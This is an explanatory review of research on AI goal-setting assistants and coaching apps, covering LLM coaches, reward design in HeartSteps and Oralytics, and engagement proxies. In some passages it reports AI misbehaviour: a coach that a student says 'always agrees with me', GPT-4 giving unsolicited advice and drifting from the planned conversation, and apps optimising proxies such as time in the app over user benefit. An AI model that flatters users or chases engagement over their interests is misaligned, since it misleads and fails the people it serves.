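Lost autonomy is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison with goals people chose themselves also reflects other differences. People who chose for themselves rated the goal they considered *most important*, whereas a random pick from a list of five or more is usually a less important goal, which people may care less about for reasons unrelated to autonomy. They also listed goals for the coming week, while users of the application set goals for a month and had started by thinking about their whole lives. Everyone then estimated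 their hours for the *next week*. This favours a goal that someone has already scheduled for that week, and a mean of 16.2 hours suggests that some people named their job or their studies. The gap between 2 and 8 hours is therefore a poor measure of how much a suggestion reduces motivation.

A cleaner test would have everyone list their goals and privately mark the one they would prioritise. The researchers would then present that goal to half of them as the assistant's suggestion. Since the goal would be identical, any loss of motivation would come from the suggestion itself.

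A later experiment comes closer to the question of autonomy but doesn't settle it. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on the past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, while the others retyped, word for word, three goals that a language model had drafted from their reflection. The people with AI-written goals reported less commitment (4.53 against 6.05 out of 7) and felt less strongly that the goals were theirs (4.19 against 6.22). Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals.

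Chi and colleagues' study includes the follow-up that the 2022 experiment lacked and covers the same period for both groups, although the actions are again self-reported. But the model had to infer what people wanted from a description of their year, and it may have been wrong. People with AI-written goals agreed less that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (4.92 versus 6.30). Chi and colleagues attribute the loss of motivation to a lost sense of ownership, and their statistical analysis is consistent with that. But a goal that doesn't suit someone will also feel less like their own, so the analysis can't separate the effect of poor fit from that of lost ownership.

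### Whether the users misjudged good goals

Lieder and colleagues also suggest that the algorithm may have chosen well and received low ratings because people's intuitions are biased against goals that would be objectively good for them. A bias against a particular kind of goal could explain why people preferred random suggestions to the algorithm's, which partiality towards their own choices can't. For example, an algorithm that favours short tasks would often recommend an overdue dental check-up because it needs only two hours. Many people would call the check-up dull, and some might underrate its usefulness until they had a toothache.

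However, the algorithm had no information about what was good for users beyond the values and hours they had typed in themselves. If Ruth underrates the check-up, she enters a low value for it, and the algorithm can put it first only because it's short. It would put the garage first for the same reason. Any underrated goals among its suggestions would have been there by chance, and there is no reason to expect more of them than chores that deserved their low ratings.

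There is also some evidence that the ratings are not just noise. The questions about each goal came from a questionnaire developed by Iwama, Weber and colleagues. *Development and Validation of a Goal Characteristics Questionnaire* (2021) tested it in two studies and found that its ratings helped to explain people's commitment to their goals and their well-being beyond what other measures could. This doesn't show that a goal with a high rating will turn out well, and people can be committed to a goal that is bad for them, as Ruth was to her diet.

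Settling the matter would require data on outcomes, but the 2022 experiment ended within the session. The researchers did not check whether participants pursued the suggested goals, how long the goals took or whether participants were glad afterwards. They also did not ask why a suggestion seemed helpful or unhelpful, which might have shown whether users were rejecting trivial chores or worthwhile things they didn't feel like doing. The participants were a convenience sample of mostly women (210 women and 43 men) who were paid to produce goals on request. On this evidence, a faulty ranking is the better explanation, though some bias in the users' judgement could have contributed to the low ratings.

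### Three design problems and their repairs

The paper describes three problems for anyone who builds such an assistant: aligning the algorithm's objective function with what the designers want it to achieve, helping people quantify how much their goals are worth, and preserving the user's sense of autonomy. It suggests fixes for each, mostly in a sentence or two.

They suggest changing the objective function's criterion for choosing recommendations but don't say what should replace it. Ranking by value alone would put Ruth's running club first. But it would also favour a goal worth 100 that takes 50,000 hours over one worth 90 that takes 200, which is little better as advice. Designers could at least avoid using one number to answer two different questions by listing quick jobs and long-term goals separately, so that the garage is never ranked against the club.

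Lieder and colleagues recommend interfaces that elicit more accurate values and correct systematic errors. An interface might ask Ruth how many cleared garages she would trade for the running club. If she says a thousand, the garage is worth 0.1 and drops below the club, though people may be no better at imagining a thousand garages than at using percentages. To improve time estimates, the interface could show users how long similar goals have taken other people. Unlike the 1.39 multiplier, this could correct the estimate for the garage by more than the estimate for the club. Data on clearing garages should be easy to collect, but few people have founded a children's running club, and the most personal goals will have the fewest precedents.

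Their simplest repair, meant to support autonomy, is to have the application ask whether the user wants to prioritise the top suggestion or one of the others. Ruth could then pick the running club from further down the list. This might help her motivation, but the ranking would be as bad as before, and a user in a hurry may accept whatever comes first. Designers would need to measure both how people feel about the choice and which goals they end up with.

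Some participants' comments suggest a more basic problem. On average, people in the two groups that received suggestions agreed that they could achieve the suggested goals without a to-do list app, and they would have preferred fewer goals. The authors conclude that future work should start from what users need. They propose conducting interviews and choosing a specific audience, such as university students looking for career goals with a large social benefit. These students might have a real use for help choosing between distant goals, but the value and duration of such goals are also the hardest to estimate.

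The group does not appear to have tested these repairs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page, *Computing Optimal Sub-Goals*, lists the 2022 experiment and a theoretical paper from 2023, but no second trial of the assistant. The theoretical paper, *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (Singhi, Mohnert and colleagues, 2023), addresses which subgoals to set when a problem is too complex for people to plan in full. The water-drinking experiment that Lieder and colleagues published in 2024 didn't test goal suggestions either. An unpublished trial may exist, but the published record doesn't show that a better scale, better time estimates or a choice of suggestions would have beaten the random picks.

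Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested an AI coach that left the choice of goal with the user. In their preprint, *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, they randomised 517 employed adults to set career goals with the coach, with a written questionnaire or with no support. Among the 323 people in the final analysis, those with the coach reported more progress after two weeks than those without support (3.45 against 3.02 out of 7), but not significantly more than those with the questionnaire (3.34). Self-concordance was about the same in all three groups, and the researchers suggest that there was little room to improve it because everyone had chosen their own goals. The trial had no group for whom the AI chose the goals, so it can't show whether leaving the choice to users prevented a loss of motivation.

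In a related proposal, Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft of a goal and the AI suggest revisions. They also recommend asking users "Does this feel like your goal?" before they start work on it, and helping those who say no revise it. They tested neither idea. Their experiment compared only goals written entirely by the user with goals written entirely by the model.

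## How language-model coaches shape the goals people set

After a user names a goal, many language-model coaches ask questions until the goal is in a form they will accept. The user still makes the final choice, but the coach's questions determine which parts of the goal get attention. A coach that asks "by what date?" but never "why?" will tend to produce different goals from one that does the reverse.

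### Where a coach's values come from

When Ruth tells a language-model coach that she wants to be healthier, the goal she ends up with depends partly on her values. It also depends on the model's training, the designer's prompt and the coaching framework, each of which reflects someone else's view of what a good goal is.

During training, people rank a model's responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that project managers and clients, rather than these annotators, often decide which values to reward. Developers add their own priorities when they choose the data and the training objectives. Together, these choices give a coach defaults that it follows whenever its instructions don't cover the case.

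One such default is to give advice readily. In *GPTCoach*, Jörke, Vainio and colleagues (2024) built a physical-activity coach on OpenAI's GPT-4. They found that, with ordinary prompting, the model strayed from the planned conversation and strongly tended to give unsolicited advice. Developers had trained it to answer questions, but coaching requires it to ask them. Ruth might get a weight-loss plan before the model has asked what she wants the energy for.

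Other defaults affect what the assistant recommends. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a model to label the values that Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations from one week of February 2025. Claude emphasized healthy boundaries and mutual respect disproportionately often when people asked about relationships. It strongly supported the user's own values in 28.2% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In another 6.6% it reframed them, acknowledging the user's values while adding a different perspective. It did this most often when people wanted psychological or interpersonal advice, as they do in many conversations about personal goals.

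Recommending healthy boundaries is sensible, but it assumes a view of family life that someone who puts duty to her parents first may not share. The figures are also old, because most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The company's newer study of guidance conversations, from 2026, measured sycophancy rather than which values come up in the model's responses.

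A designer's prompt can override the defaults and also fix the subject of the goal in advance. Jörke and colleagues based their coach on Active Choices, a Stanford counselling programme that promotes physical activity. The programme encourages its coaches to steer the discussion back to exercise when a client brings up sleep, weight or mental health, and the chatbot does much the same. If Ruth is tired because she sleeps badly, a coach like this will still help her set an exercise goal.

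Many designers also use the SMART framework, which holds that a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. People expand the acronym in different ways. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026), which describes a coach for university students, gives the R as "realistic" when reviewing earlier work and as "relevant" when describing its own system. "Relevant" prompts the coach to ask why the goal matters to the person, but if the R stands for "realistic", a goal can pass all five tests without anyone asking why it matters.

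### One step in a goal-setting chatbot

*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a coach puts these choices into practice. Schimpf also led the trial of career goals in the previous section, but this is a separate experiment with a different system. The chatbot is a phone app that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its designers divided the conversation into *states*, one for each step of setting a goal, because language models tend to drift during long structured conversations. The user chooses a type of goal, makes it specific, adjusts its difficulty, and then picks an action, followed by a cue for that action. In the most demanding versions, each state has its own prompt and condition for moving on.

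In the state that makes a goal specific, the prompt includes the goal the user has just chosen and requires a clear time, such as an exact date, and a measurable outcome, such as running 5 km in under 20 minutes. If either is missing, the model must keep asking about it, one question at a time. It may not add anything of its own when it summarises the goal. Once the model judges that both requirements are met, it calls a *function*, a command that passes information to the app's server. This function accepts only the text of the finished goal. The server checks the call before moving the conversation to the next state.

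Suppose Ruth enters "lose 10 kg by June". The goal already has a number, so the bot might ask only for a day, and when she says the 1st, it would save "lose 10 kg by 1 June". If she had written "have more energy for my children", it would have kept asking until she gave a number and a date. The bot would therefore almost immediately accept the goal that makes her tired, and treat the one closest to what she cares about as incomplete. Ruth might well mention her children while answering, but the function has no field for the reason behind a goal, so the saved goal would leave them out.

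In the versions of the bot that offer suggestions, another prompt has the model propose three ways to make a performance goal more challenging but still achievable, by raising the target or allowing less time. Ruth might see "lose 12 kg by 1 June" or "lose 10 kg by 1 May". Goal-setting theory favours harder goals, but a harder version of this one would take her further from what she wants.

### What the trial found

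Schimpf and colleagues tested five versions of the bot in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Between 17 and 22 December 2024, they recruited participants in the UK through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one version. The analysis covers the 543 people who passed the attention checks. Participants chose their own goals, which ranged from running a marathon to learning Python. Most finished the experiment in 10 to 15 minutes.

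The control bot sent two fixed messages, one explaining what makes a good goal and the other explaining if-then plans. The guidance bot covered the same material in scripted steps. Neither used a language model. The remaining bots added tailored examples, follow-up questions about missing details, or both.

| Version | Specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
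|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: two fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance: scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Full: all three features | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Two raters scored the goals for specificity and the plans for quality, while participants rated their own commitment and intention to act. Scripted guidance significantly improved specificity and plan quality over the control bot, and feedback significantly improved both further. Suggestions had no detectable benefit. Plans were somewhat worse with suggestions than with guidance alone, but the researchers tested only for improvements, so their analysis could not show whether this decline was significant.

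The researchers report no direct test of the full bot against the control bot on specificity or plan quality. There is little doubt that the full bot did better on both, though, since it significantly outscored the guidance bot, which significantly outscored the control. The evidence that the full bot did better than the feedback bot is much weaker. The full bot scored slightly higher on specificity (p = .044), a result the researchers say to treat with caution, and no higher on plan quality.

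The effect on commitment is less clear because the paper reports two incompatible results. In the main text, people who used the full bot were 0.10 points less committed than those who used the control bot, a nonsignificant difference (p = .127). An appendix table gives a significant difference of 0.24 points (p = .005). The appendix is probably right, because the group averages, 4.22 and 3.96, differ by 0.26. Intention to act was also significantly lower with the full bot (p = .005), although this was an exploratory analysis of a single question.

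The full bot seemed more human to its users, and people who felt more of this human contact tended to be more committed. In the researchers' statistical model, the feeling of human contact raised commitment by 0.08 points, while everything else about the bot lowered it by 0.32. This split is less certain than the overall drop because the researchers could randomly assign people to bots but not to a feeling of human contact.

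### A well-formed goal can still be a bad one

The gains in specificity and plan quality partly result from how the researchers scored them. Raters gave up to two points for a time frame and up to two for a measurable outcome. The feedback bot and the full bot require both before they move on, so a high score mostly confirms that the bots followed their prompts and isn't independent evidence that the goals were better. That confirmation is still useful, because the control bot explained the same criteria and its users averaged only 2.15.

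The measure of plan quality has a similar problem. A plan scored zero unless it was in if-then form or close to it. The scoring guide lists "I will run tomorrow at 6pm" as an example of a zero, even though it names an action and a time. Some of the control group's plans may therefore have been usable despite scoring zero.

The guide also shows how scoring a goal's form can reward a proxy. For someone with anxiety, "feel less anxious" earns no points for measurement, while "reduce anxiety score by 20% in three months" earns full marks if the person names the questionnaire used. The person wants to feel less anxious, but could reach the second goal just by answering the questionnaire differently. The measure can still help them check progress, but they get no credit for keeping the original wish alongside it.

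The study did not measure whether the goals served people's values. "Lose 10 kg by 1 June" would get four out of four for specificity, and Ruth might add a well-formed plan for skipping dinner. Schimpf and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how to refine a stated goal, not which goal to pursue. They recommend that a coach first help people look for the broader aims behind a goal and compare the future they hope for with the obstacles in their way.

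This gap also makes the drop in commitment hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that detailed questions may have made people more aware of the effort involved, or left them feeling less in control. It may also be easier to feel committed to a vague goal, such as getting fitter, than to a specific one, such as running at 6 a.m. on Tuesdays.

Schimpf and colleagues add that lower commitment could protect people from sticking to a goal that doesn't suit them. Ruth might lose interest in the diet once she had to name the meals she would skip, which would do her some good, or in running with her daughter because the bot had nagged her about dates, which would do her harm. Either would lower the average commitment. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask people why their commitment had changed and check later whether they were glad of it, but this experiment ended with a questionnaire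 straight after the chat.

### Asking about values before goals

GROW, the students' coach, asks about values before any goal is set. Its designers at New York University Abu Dhabi combined SMART with ideas from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, a psychotherapy that encourages people to act on their values even when they have difficult thoughts and feelings. They present the coach as everyday support, not therapy.

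The coach first asks about personality and ways of coping, then goes through a version of the Bull's-Eye Values Survey, which covers work or study, relationships, personal growth or health, and leisure. For each area, it asks what kind of person the student wants to be, or what matters to them, and then how close their recent actions come to that on a scale from 1 to 7. It summarises the answers, points out the highest- and lowest-scoring areas and saves the results before turning to goals.

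Ruth might say that she wants to be a mother with energy for her children and give herself a 2. That answer would be in her user model when she proposed to lose 10 kg. The bots in the trial that Schimpf and colleagues presented at the CHI conference would have saved less. But the coach might still not use the answer. The goal-setting prompt requires a goal to be "tied to" a value, and Ruth's diet is tied to health. The prompt contains no instruction to check whether the goal would damage something else the student has said matters, such as dinner with her children.

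Asking about values first also doesn't guarantee that they determine the goal. In one sample conversation from Shah and colleagues, a computer science student called Miya says that she wants to succeed, get good grades and make time for the people in her life, and she scores her efforts 3 out of 7. A sample of the goal-setting stage begins with the coach offering a choice of stress, sleep, study rhythm or relationships. The student picks stress and settles on playing the guitar for ten minutes a day. This may be a good goal, but the coach chose the topics the student could pick from. The coach asks why the goal matters only after the student has fixed the activity, its length and its frequency, when the student is more likely to justify the plan than to change it.

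The coach estimates progress from what students say in the chat, so its prompt requires goals with countable targets, such as three evening wind-downs a week. For each goal, it must fill in fields such as the measure, time frame, steps and likely obstacles, but the system stores the value the goal serves separately. A student who wants to be a better friend can easily end up with a target for the number of messages they send.

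Five professionals, three of them clinical psychologists, tried the system before any students did. They rated its use of SMART goals 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness and its values survey 4.2. Thirty undergraduates then completed a one-week trial, with four required days of use and three optional ones. The researchers had screened out applicants with more severe symptoms of depression. In the final survey, 87% of the students called the coach somewhat or very helpful for their goals. They rated the dashboard's progress tracker slightly more useful than its chart comparing their actions with their values (3.80 against 3.47 out of 5).

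One student said the dashboard had helped them adjust their priorities, as the designers had hoped. Another complained that the coach "always agrees with me" and wished it asked more questions. Once use became optional, 11 students kept talking to the coach daily and eight stopped altogether, often because of exams.

The trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether reflecting on values first improved the goals. The researchers also didn't assess how well each goal matched the student's earlier answers, which they could have done easily by asking independent raters to match the goals to the values. In a stronger test, researchers would assign some students to discuss their values before choosing a goal and others to do so afterwards. If the order matters, the first group should choose different goals from the second, and the second should be more likely to want to change theirs.

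### Who leads the conversation

The same laboratory also studied what students say to such a coach. For *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026), Shah, Lalwani and colleagues collected 4,352 messages exchanged over one week between 38 students and a wellbeing coach that used SMART goals. They classified only the students' messages, which made up about half of the total.

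They labelled 20.8% of the students' messages as *agency*, meaning the student took the initiative or decided on a next step, and 10.5% as *autonomy*, meaning the student stated a preference or set a boundary. They labelled 5.8% as *negotiation*, in which the student rejected or reshaped a suggestion, and 4.9% as *compliance*, in which the student accepted one without much change. A message could have several labels. Thirty of the 38 students negotiated at least once, and thirty complied at least once. One student corrected a target for intense exercise from 30 minutes a week to 180, and another said that a 9 p.m. deadline put them under pressure.

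Shah and colleagues conclude that students often shared control of these conversations and that a coach should treat negotiation as a sign of engagement. The examples support this and show that users can correct a badly set goal in one sentence. However, the counts don't measure how much the coach influenced the goals. The researchers did not classify the coach's messages, so readers can't work out what share of its suggestions students accepted. Their definition of agency includes acting on the coach's earlier guidance, so a student who followed a suggestion could count as taking the initiative. A student who answers "every day" when the coach asks how often has also accepted that the goal needs a frequency, although the answer doesn't look like compliance.

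Jörke and colleagues tried to limit the coach's influence through its conversational style. They first interviewed 12 health professionals and 10 people who might want coaching. The professionals described their work as helping clients find their own way, and one compared it to sitting in the passenger seat. Several mentioned *motivational interviewing*, a counselling method that uses open questions and reflective listening to draw out a person's own reasons for change.

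To produce this style, the designers split each reply into several steps. One call to the model checks whether the current topic is finished. Another picks one of 11 conversational strategies, such as reflecting back what the client said or asking permission before giving advice. A further call writes the reply using that strategy. One strategy is to raise a concern about the client's goal or plan, which lets the coach question a goal as well as refine it. But the designers' example is a concern about a client's plan to cut down on workouts. There, the coach judges the plan by the programme's aim of more exercise, which may not be what matters most to the client.

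Sixteen people each spent an hour with the coach, which had access to three months of their activity data. Trained coders classified 93% of its behaviour as either consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral. Giving information counts as neutral, so the figure mainly shows that the coach seldom tried to persuade or confront anyone. The coach also followed motivational interviewing better than plain GPT-4 when both continued 160 simulated conversations. Participants felt supported (4.8 out of 5) and mostly disagreed that the advice was unsolicited.

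Some participants wanted less restraint. One found the questions overwhelming, and another wanted a taskmaster but realised they would prefer kindness on a bad day. All but one had said beforehand that they wanted to be more active, so the study hardly tested what happens when a person's values differ from the programme's aim. It also covered only a first session and did not follow up on the goals people set.

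### Does talking to a coach help people reach their goals?

The same research group later put this coach into *Bloom*, a phone app where it appears as a cartoon bee called Beebo. In a four-week randomised trial with 54 people, *Bloom* (2025) compared the app with a version that had no language model. The number of people who met the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week doubled in both groups, and the researchers found no advantage for the group with the coach. But people who had the coach reported more enjoyment of exercise, more confidence and a greater sense of control over their goals. According to Ziems and colleagues, they also came to count more kinds of movement as exercise and were kinder to themselves when they missed a target.

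They also used the app about five times as much over these four weeks, but they did not exercise more. If the developers had set out to maximise time in the app, they could have declared a large success, even though that time was only a proxy for the activity the app was meant to encourage.

The changes in attitude could still matter later, since people who enjoy exercise may keep it up longer, but four weeks is too short to find out. Ziems and colleagues, who include two of the coach's designers, credit the most important changes to the design process rather than the model's capability. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody in it used an equally capable model without the careful design.

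Human coaches are a more demanding comparison. Schimpf and colleagues summarise 2022 work by Nicky Terblanche and others, which found that people with a coaching chatbot attained their goals about as well as people with human coaches. Both groups did better than people who received only information. But the chatbot and the human coaches were tested in separate ten-month trials, so no one was randomly assigned between the two, and differences between the participants could have hidden a real gap. The chatbot also predated ChatGPT and followed a script. When Terblanche compared scripted and language-model chatbots in 2024, the language model did no better at helping people set goals about adopting technology.

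In the CHI trial, too, a script without a language model produced a good part of the improvement in people's plans. A designer who only wants users to add a date and a cue may not need a language model. The stronger reason to use one is that it can respond to an answer nobody wrote a script for, such as Ruth's remark that she is dieting to have more energy and has never been so tired. Scores for goal attainment can't show whether a coach does this well. They measure how close people came to the goals they set, so Ruth would count as a success if she lost the 10 kg by June, even if she were still tired.

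## How assistants infer goals from behaviour

Coaches learn what Ruth wants mainly by asking her, whereas prompting apps rely mostly on what she does. If she walks after Tuesday's prompt and ignores Wednesday's, the app adjusts its plans for Thursday. Ruth doesn't have to say anything, but the app has to treat her behaviour as evidence of what is good for her, as Gabriel's revealed-preference target does. Researchers have published the reward formulas of two such apps, HeartSteps for walking and Oralytics for toothbrushing. In both, the designers fix the goal and the software learns when a prompt will get a response, so neither app infers which goals a person has.

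### How HeartSteps learns when to prompt

HeartSteps suggests short walks to people who sit for much of the day. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm behind the app's second version, which decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. The app first gathers data including the temperature and the person's location, steps in the past half hour and total steps the previous day. If the person seems to be driving, it sends nothing.

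Otherwise the algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would add to the person's steps and compares this with a threshold that represents the harm another prompt might do later. It then sends the suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the benefit exceeds the threshold. This method, *Thompson sampling*, makes the app experiment more when it is unsure. The designers also keep the probability between 10% and 80%, so that the app keeps trying both sending and not sending and can detect changes in the person's habits.

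Thirty minutes later, the app scores the result:

reward = log(steps in the 30 minutes after the decision)

Because the score uses the logarithm of the step count, going from 100 to 200 steps counts about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Every night the algorithm uses the day's scores to revise its estimates. According to the trial protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, someone who responds well in the mornings will get more morning suggestions, and someone whose response drops will get fewer, "to give the individual a break".

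The threshold depends on a running count of recent suggestions, called the *dosage*. At each decision point, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent any suggestion since the previous decision point. Each suggestion's contribution therefore halves in just under three days. Liao and colleagues added the dosage because, in the first HeartSteps trial, people who had recently received many suggestions responded less to the next one and walked less afterwards.

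Steps in the next half hour are a convenient proxy because a wristband can count them and the app gets feedback quickly. But if Ruth was going to walk the dog at six and a prompt gets her out at five instead, the app receives the full reward even though she walks no further that day.

### What the HeartSteps trials found

The first trial followed 37 healthy but sedentary adults for 42 days, using a version of the app that did not learn. At each decision point when a person was available, the app randomly sent nothing (40% chance), suggested a walk (30%) or suggested a stretch (30%), according to *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (2025). This design, called a *micro-randomised trial*, lets researchers estimate the effect of a prompt by comparing moments with and without one, even though everybody uses the same app.

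*The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyses 6,061 decision points from the trial and finds that the effect on the next half hour declined over the six weeks. By the end, an app that relied on the average for the whole study would therefore overestimate the effect of its prompts.

There is only weak evidence that the short walks added up to a habit, as the designers hoped. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) estimates that suggestions in the first five weeks raised people's average daily steps in the sixth by 69, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 107 to a gain of 245. With only 37 participants, the trial can't rule out either a useful lasting effect or none. The earliest suggestions may have added 344 steps a day, and later ones much less.

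*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists three later trials that used the learning algorithm. Two enrolled cardiac patients in Seattle, 59 for six months and 60 for nine, and the third enrolled 79 overweight adults in Southern California for a year. In 2019, Liao and colleagues had described the first of these as a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The Seattle participants walked most around midday, while the Californians, whose trial began after the start of the pandemic, walked most in the early morning and late afternoon. An algorithm that began with the Seattle data would therefore have started with a poor estimate of when the Californians walked.

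The app can correct that picture only by experimenting on its users, and Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that badly chosen prompts can burden people until they delete the app. Xu and colleagues therefore built a simulator so that designers could test an algorithm before using it on people. They trained it on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers, then refined it with data from earlier HeartSteps trials. It reproduced people's walking patterns better than simpler simulators did, but the researchers have yet to show that it leads to better prompts.

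The HeartSteps team has decided to change a misspecified reward that had been in use for several years. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that whether people keep exercising depends more on how they feel about it than on short bursts of activity. The next version of HeartSteps will therefore measure success by how people feel about physical activity, and will pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. The new measure is also a proxy, because Ruth could come to like walking without doing much of it.

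### Why the Oralytics reward includes a cost for prompting

Oralytics uses a toothbrush with sensors and a phone app that can send an encouraging message an hour before the user's normal morning and evening brushing times. Its designers used a *contextual bandit*, a simple learning algorithm that optimizes only the immediate reward of each choice. A more complex algorithm could learn how today's message affects next week's brushing, but it would need more data than 140 decisions per person can provide.

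This simplicity creates a problem, which Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out to solve. They assume that a message never makes the next brushing worse. A bandit would then have little reason ever to stay silent, even if people gradually stopped noticing its messages. The designers therefore subtract a cost from the reward:

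R = Q − C

Here Q is the quality of the brushing that follows, measured in seconds:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the time spent brushing and P the time spent pressing too hard. The 180-second cap keeps the algorithm from encouraging people to brush for too long. Q is itself a proxy. The designers considered measuring how evenly people brush different parts of the mouth, but the data were missing from about 18% of sessions in a pilot study, so they left it out. Someone who brushes only their front teeth for two minutes can therefore get a good score.

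The cost C is zero when the app sends no message. When it sends one, C depends on the past week, with recent days counting more. The weights the designers planned to use in 2022 gave the following costs.

| Messages in the past week | Cost if the person brushes well | Cost if the person brushes poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 50% of brushings | 0 | 0 |
| About 50% to 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Over about 80% | 200 | 100 |

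Users count as good brushers if their weekly average is above 111 seconds. The penalty applies to them sooner because the designers expect unnecessary messages to annoy them.

Suppose Ruth brushes well and got a message before 60% of her recent brushings. Tonight she would score 110 without a message and 130 with one, an immediate gain of 20 seconds. But the message would make her start to ignore later ones, so each of next week's seven messages would add only 10 seconds instead of 20.

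| Tonight | Gain tonight | Gain from next week's messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | 20 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 90 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 7 × 20 = 140 | 140 |

The message helps tonight but reduces Ruth's brushing by 50 seconds overall. An algorithm that used Q alone would compare 130 with 110 and send the message. With the cost term, it compares 130 − 100 = 30 with 110 and learns not to send it. If Ruth were about to skip brushing and a message would get her to brush for 120 seconds, the algorithm would compare 120 − 100 = 20 with 0, and the message would be worth sending.

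Like C, the points in optimal gamification correct short-sightedness, but in a person rather than an algorithm. C is a much cruder correction. Lieder and colleagues calculate their points from the full value function, while Trella and colleagues chose a few thresholds and weights for C using expert judgement and simulations. If Ruth never tires of messages, C only makes the algorithm withhold useful ones.

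To choose the weights, the designers simulated trials with 72 users. They tried three assumptions about how much less people respond when they get too many messages, and ran 100 simulated trials for each combination of weights and assumption. Under all three assumptions, the algorithm without any penalty did worst, both for the average user and for those near the bottom. But the simulated users became less responsive under the same conditions that trigger the penalty. The data behind the simulation came from 13 people who had received no messages, so the designers also had to invent the effect of messages. The simulations therefore show that the penalty helps if people tire of messages in the way the designers expect, but they don't show whether people do.

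The real trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles took part for 70 days each, though a software fault left usable data for only 72 of them. Every Sunday the algorithm updated its rule for sending messages. It used the same rule for all patients because 140 decisions from one person were too few to learn from. Sharing a rule speeds up learning, but a person who responds unusually may get messages that suit everyone else.

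All the participants had the Oralytics algorithm, so the trial wasn't designed to show whether people brush better with it than without it. A second trial should test that. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a schedule of January 2026 to September 2027. Everyone gets the electronic toothbrush and an app to record brushing, but only one group gets the personalised coaching. The main outcome is how well people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's copy of the entry.

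### When more use means less value

The registry entry for the first Oralytics trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, lists opening the app or clicking on a notification as a secondary outcome. The designers base the algorithm's reward on brushing, so merely opening the app does not increase it. A coach that helps people choose goals has no equivalent of brushing data, so its developer may be tempted to measure how much people use it, and to conclude that it is helping Ruth because she keeps coming back.

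Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain when inferring goals from behaviour fails. They wrote about social media, but their model applies to anything that offers one more item, including a coach that ends each tip by offering another. They model a person as two decision-makers, a considered self and an impulsive self. If the latest item appeals to the impulsive self, the person carries on before the considered self can weigh up whether to.

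Four numbers describe a session. An item is worth v to the considered self while it is still interested, and W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self carries on with probability p, which the authors call the *moreishness* of the content. The expected number of items in a session is then

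T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected value to the considered self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items Ruth wanted, and the second covers those she consumed after she had had enough. The unwanted items lengthen the session, but each one leaves her worse off by W, since she could have been doing something else. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

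Suppose a tip is worth 3 to Ruth, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8. She wants five tips on average, which give her a net value of (3 − 1) × 5 = 10. The developer then makes the tips harder to stop reading without making them any better.

| Moreishness (p) | Tips per session (T) | Value to Ruth (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

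As the developer raises p, Ruth's use rises from 5 tips to 14, while the value she gets falls from 10 to 1. At p = 0.92, a session would leave her worse off by 1.5, so she stops using the coach. The developer sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

More use can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and the tips hold Ruth's interest for longer, so that q rises to 8/9, she again reads nine per session, but together they are now worth 18 to her. A developer who sees only session length can't distinguish this coach from the one in the table whose nine tips are worth 6 in total.

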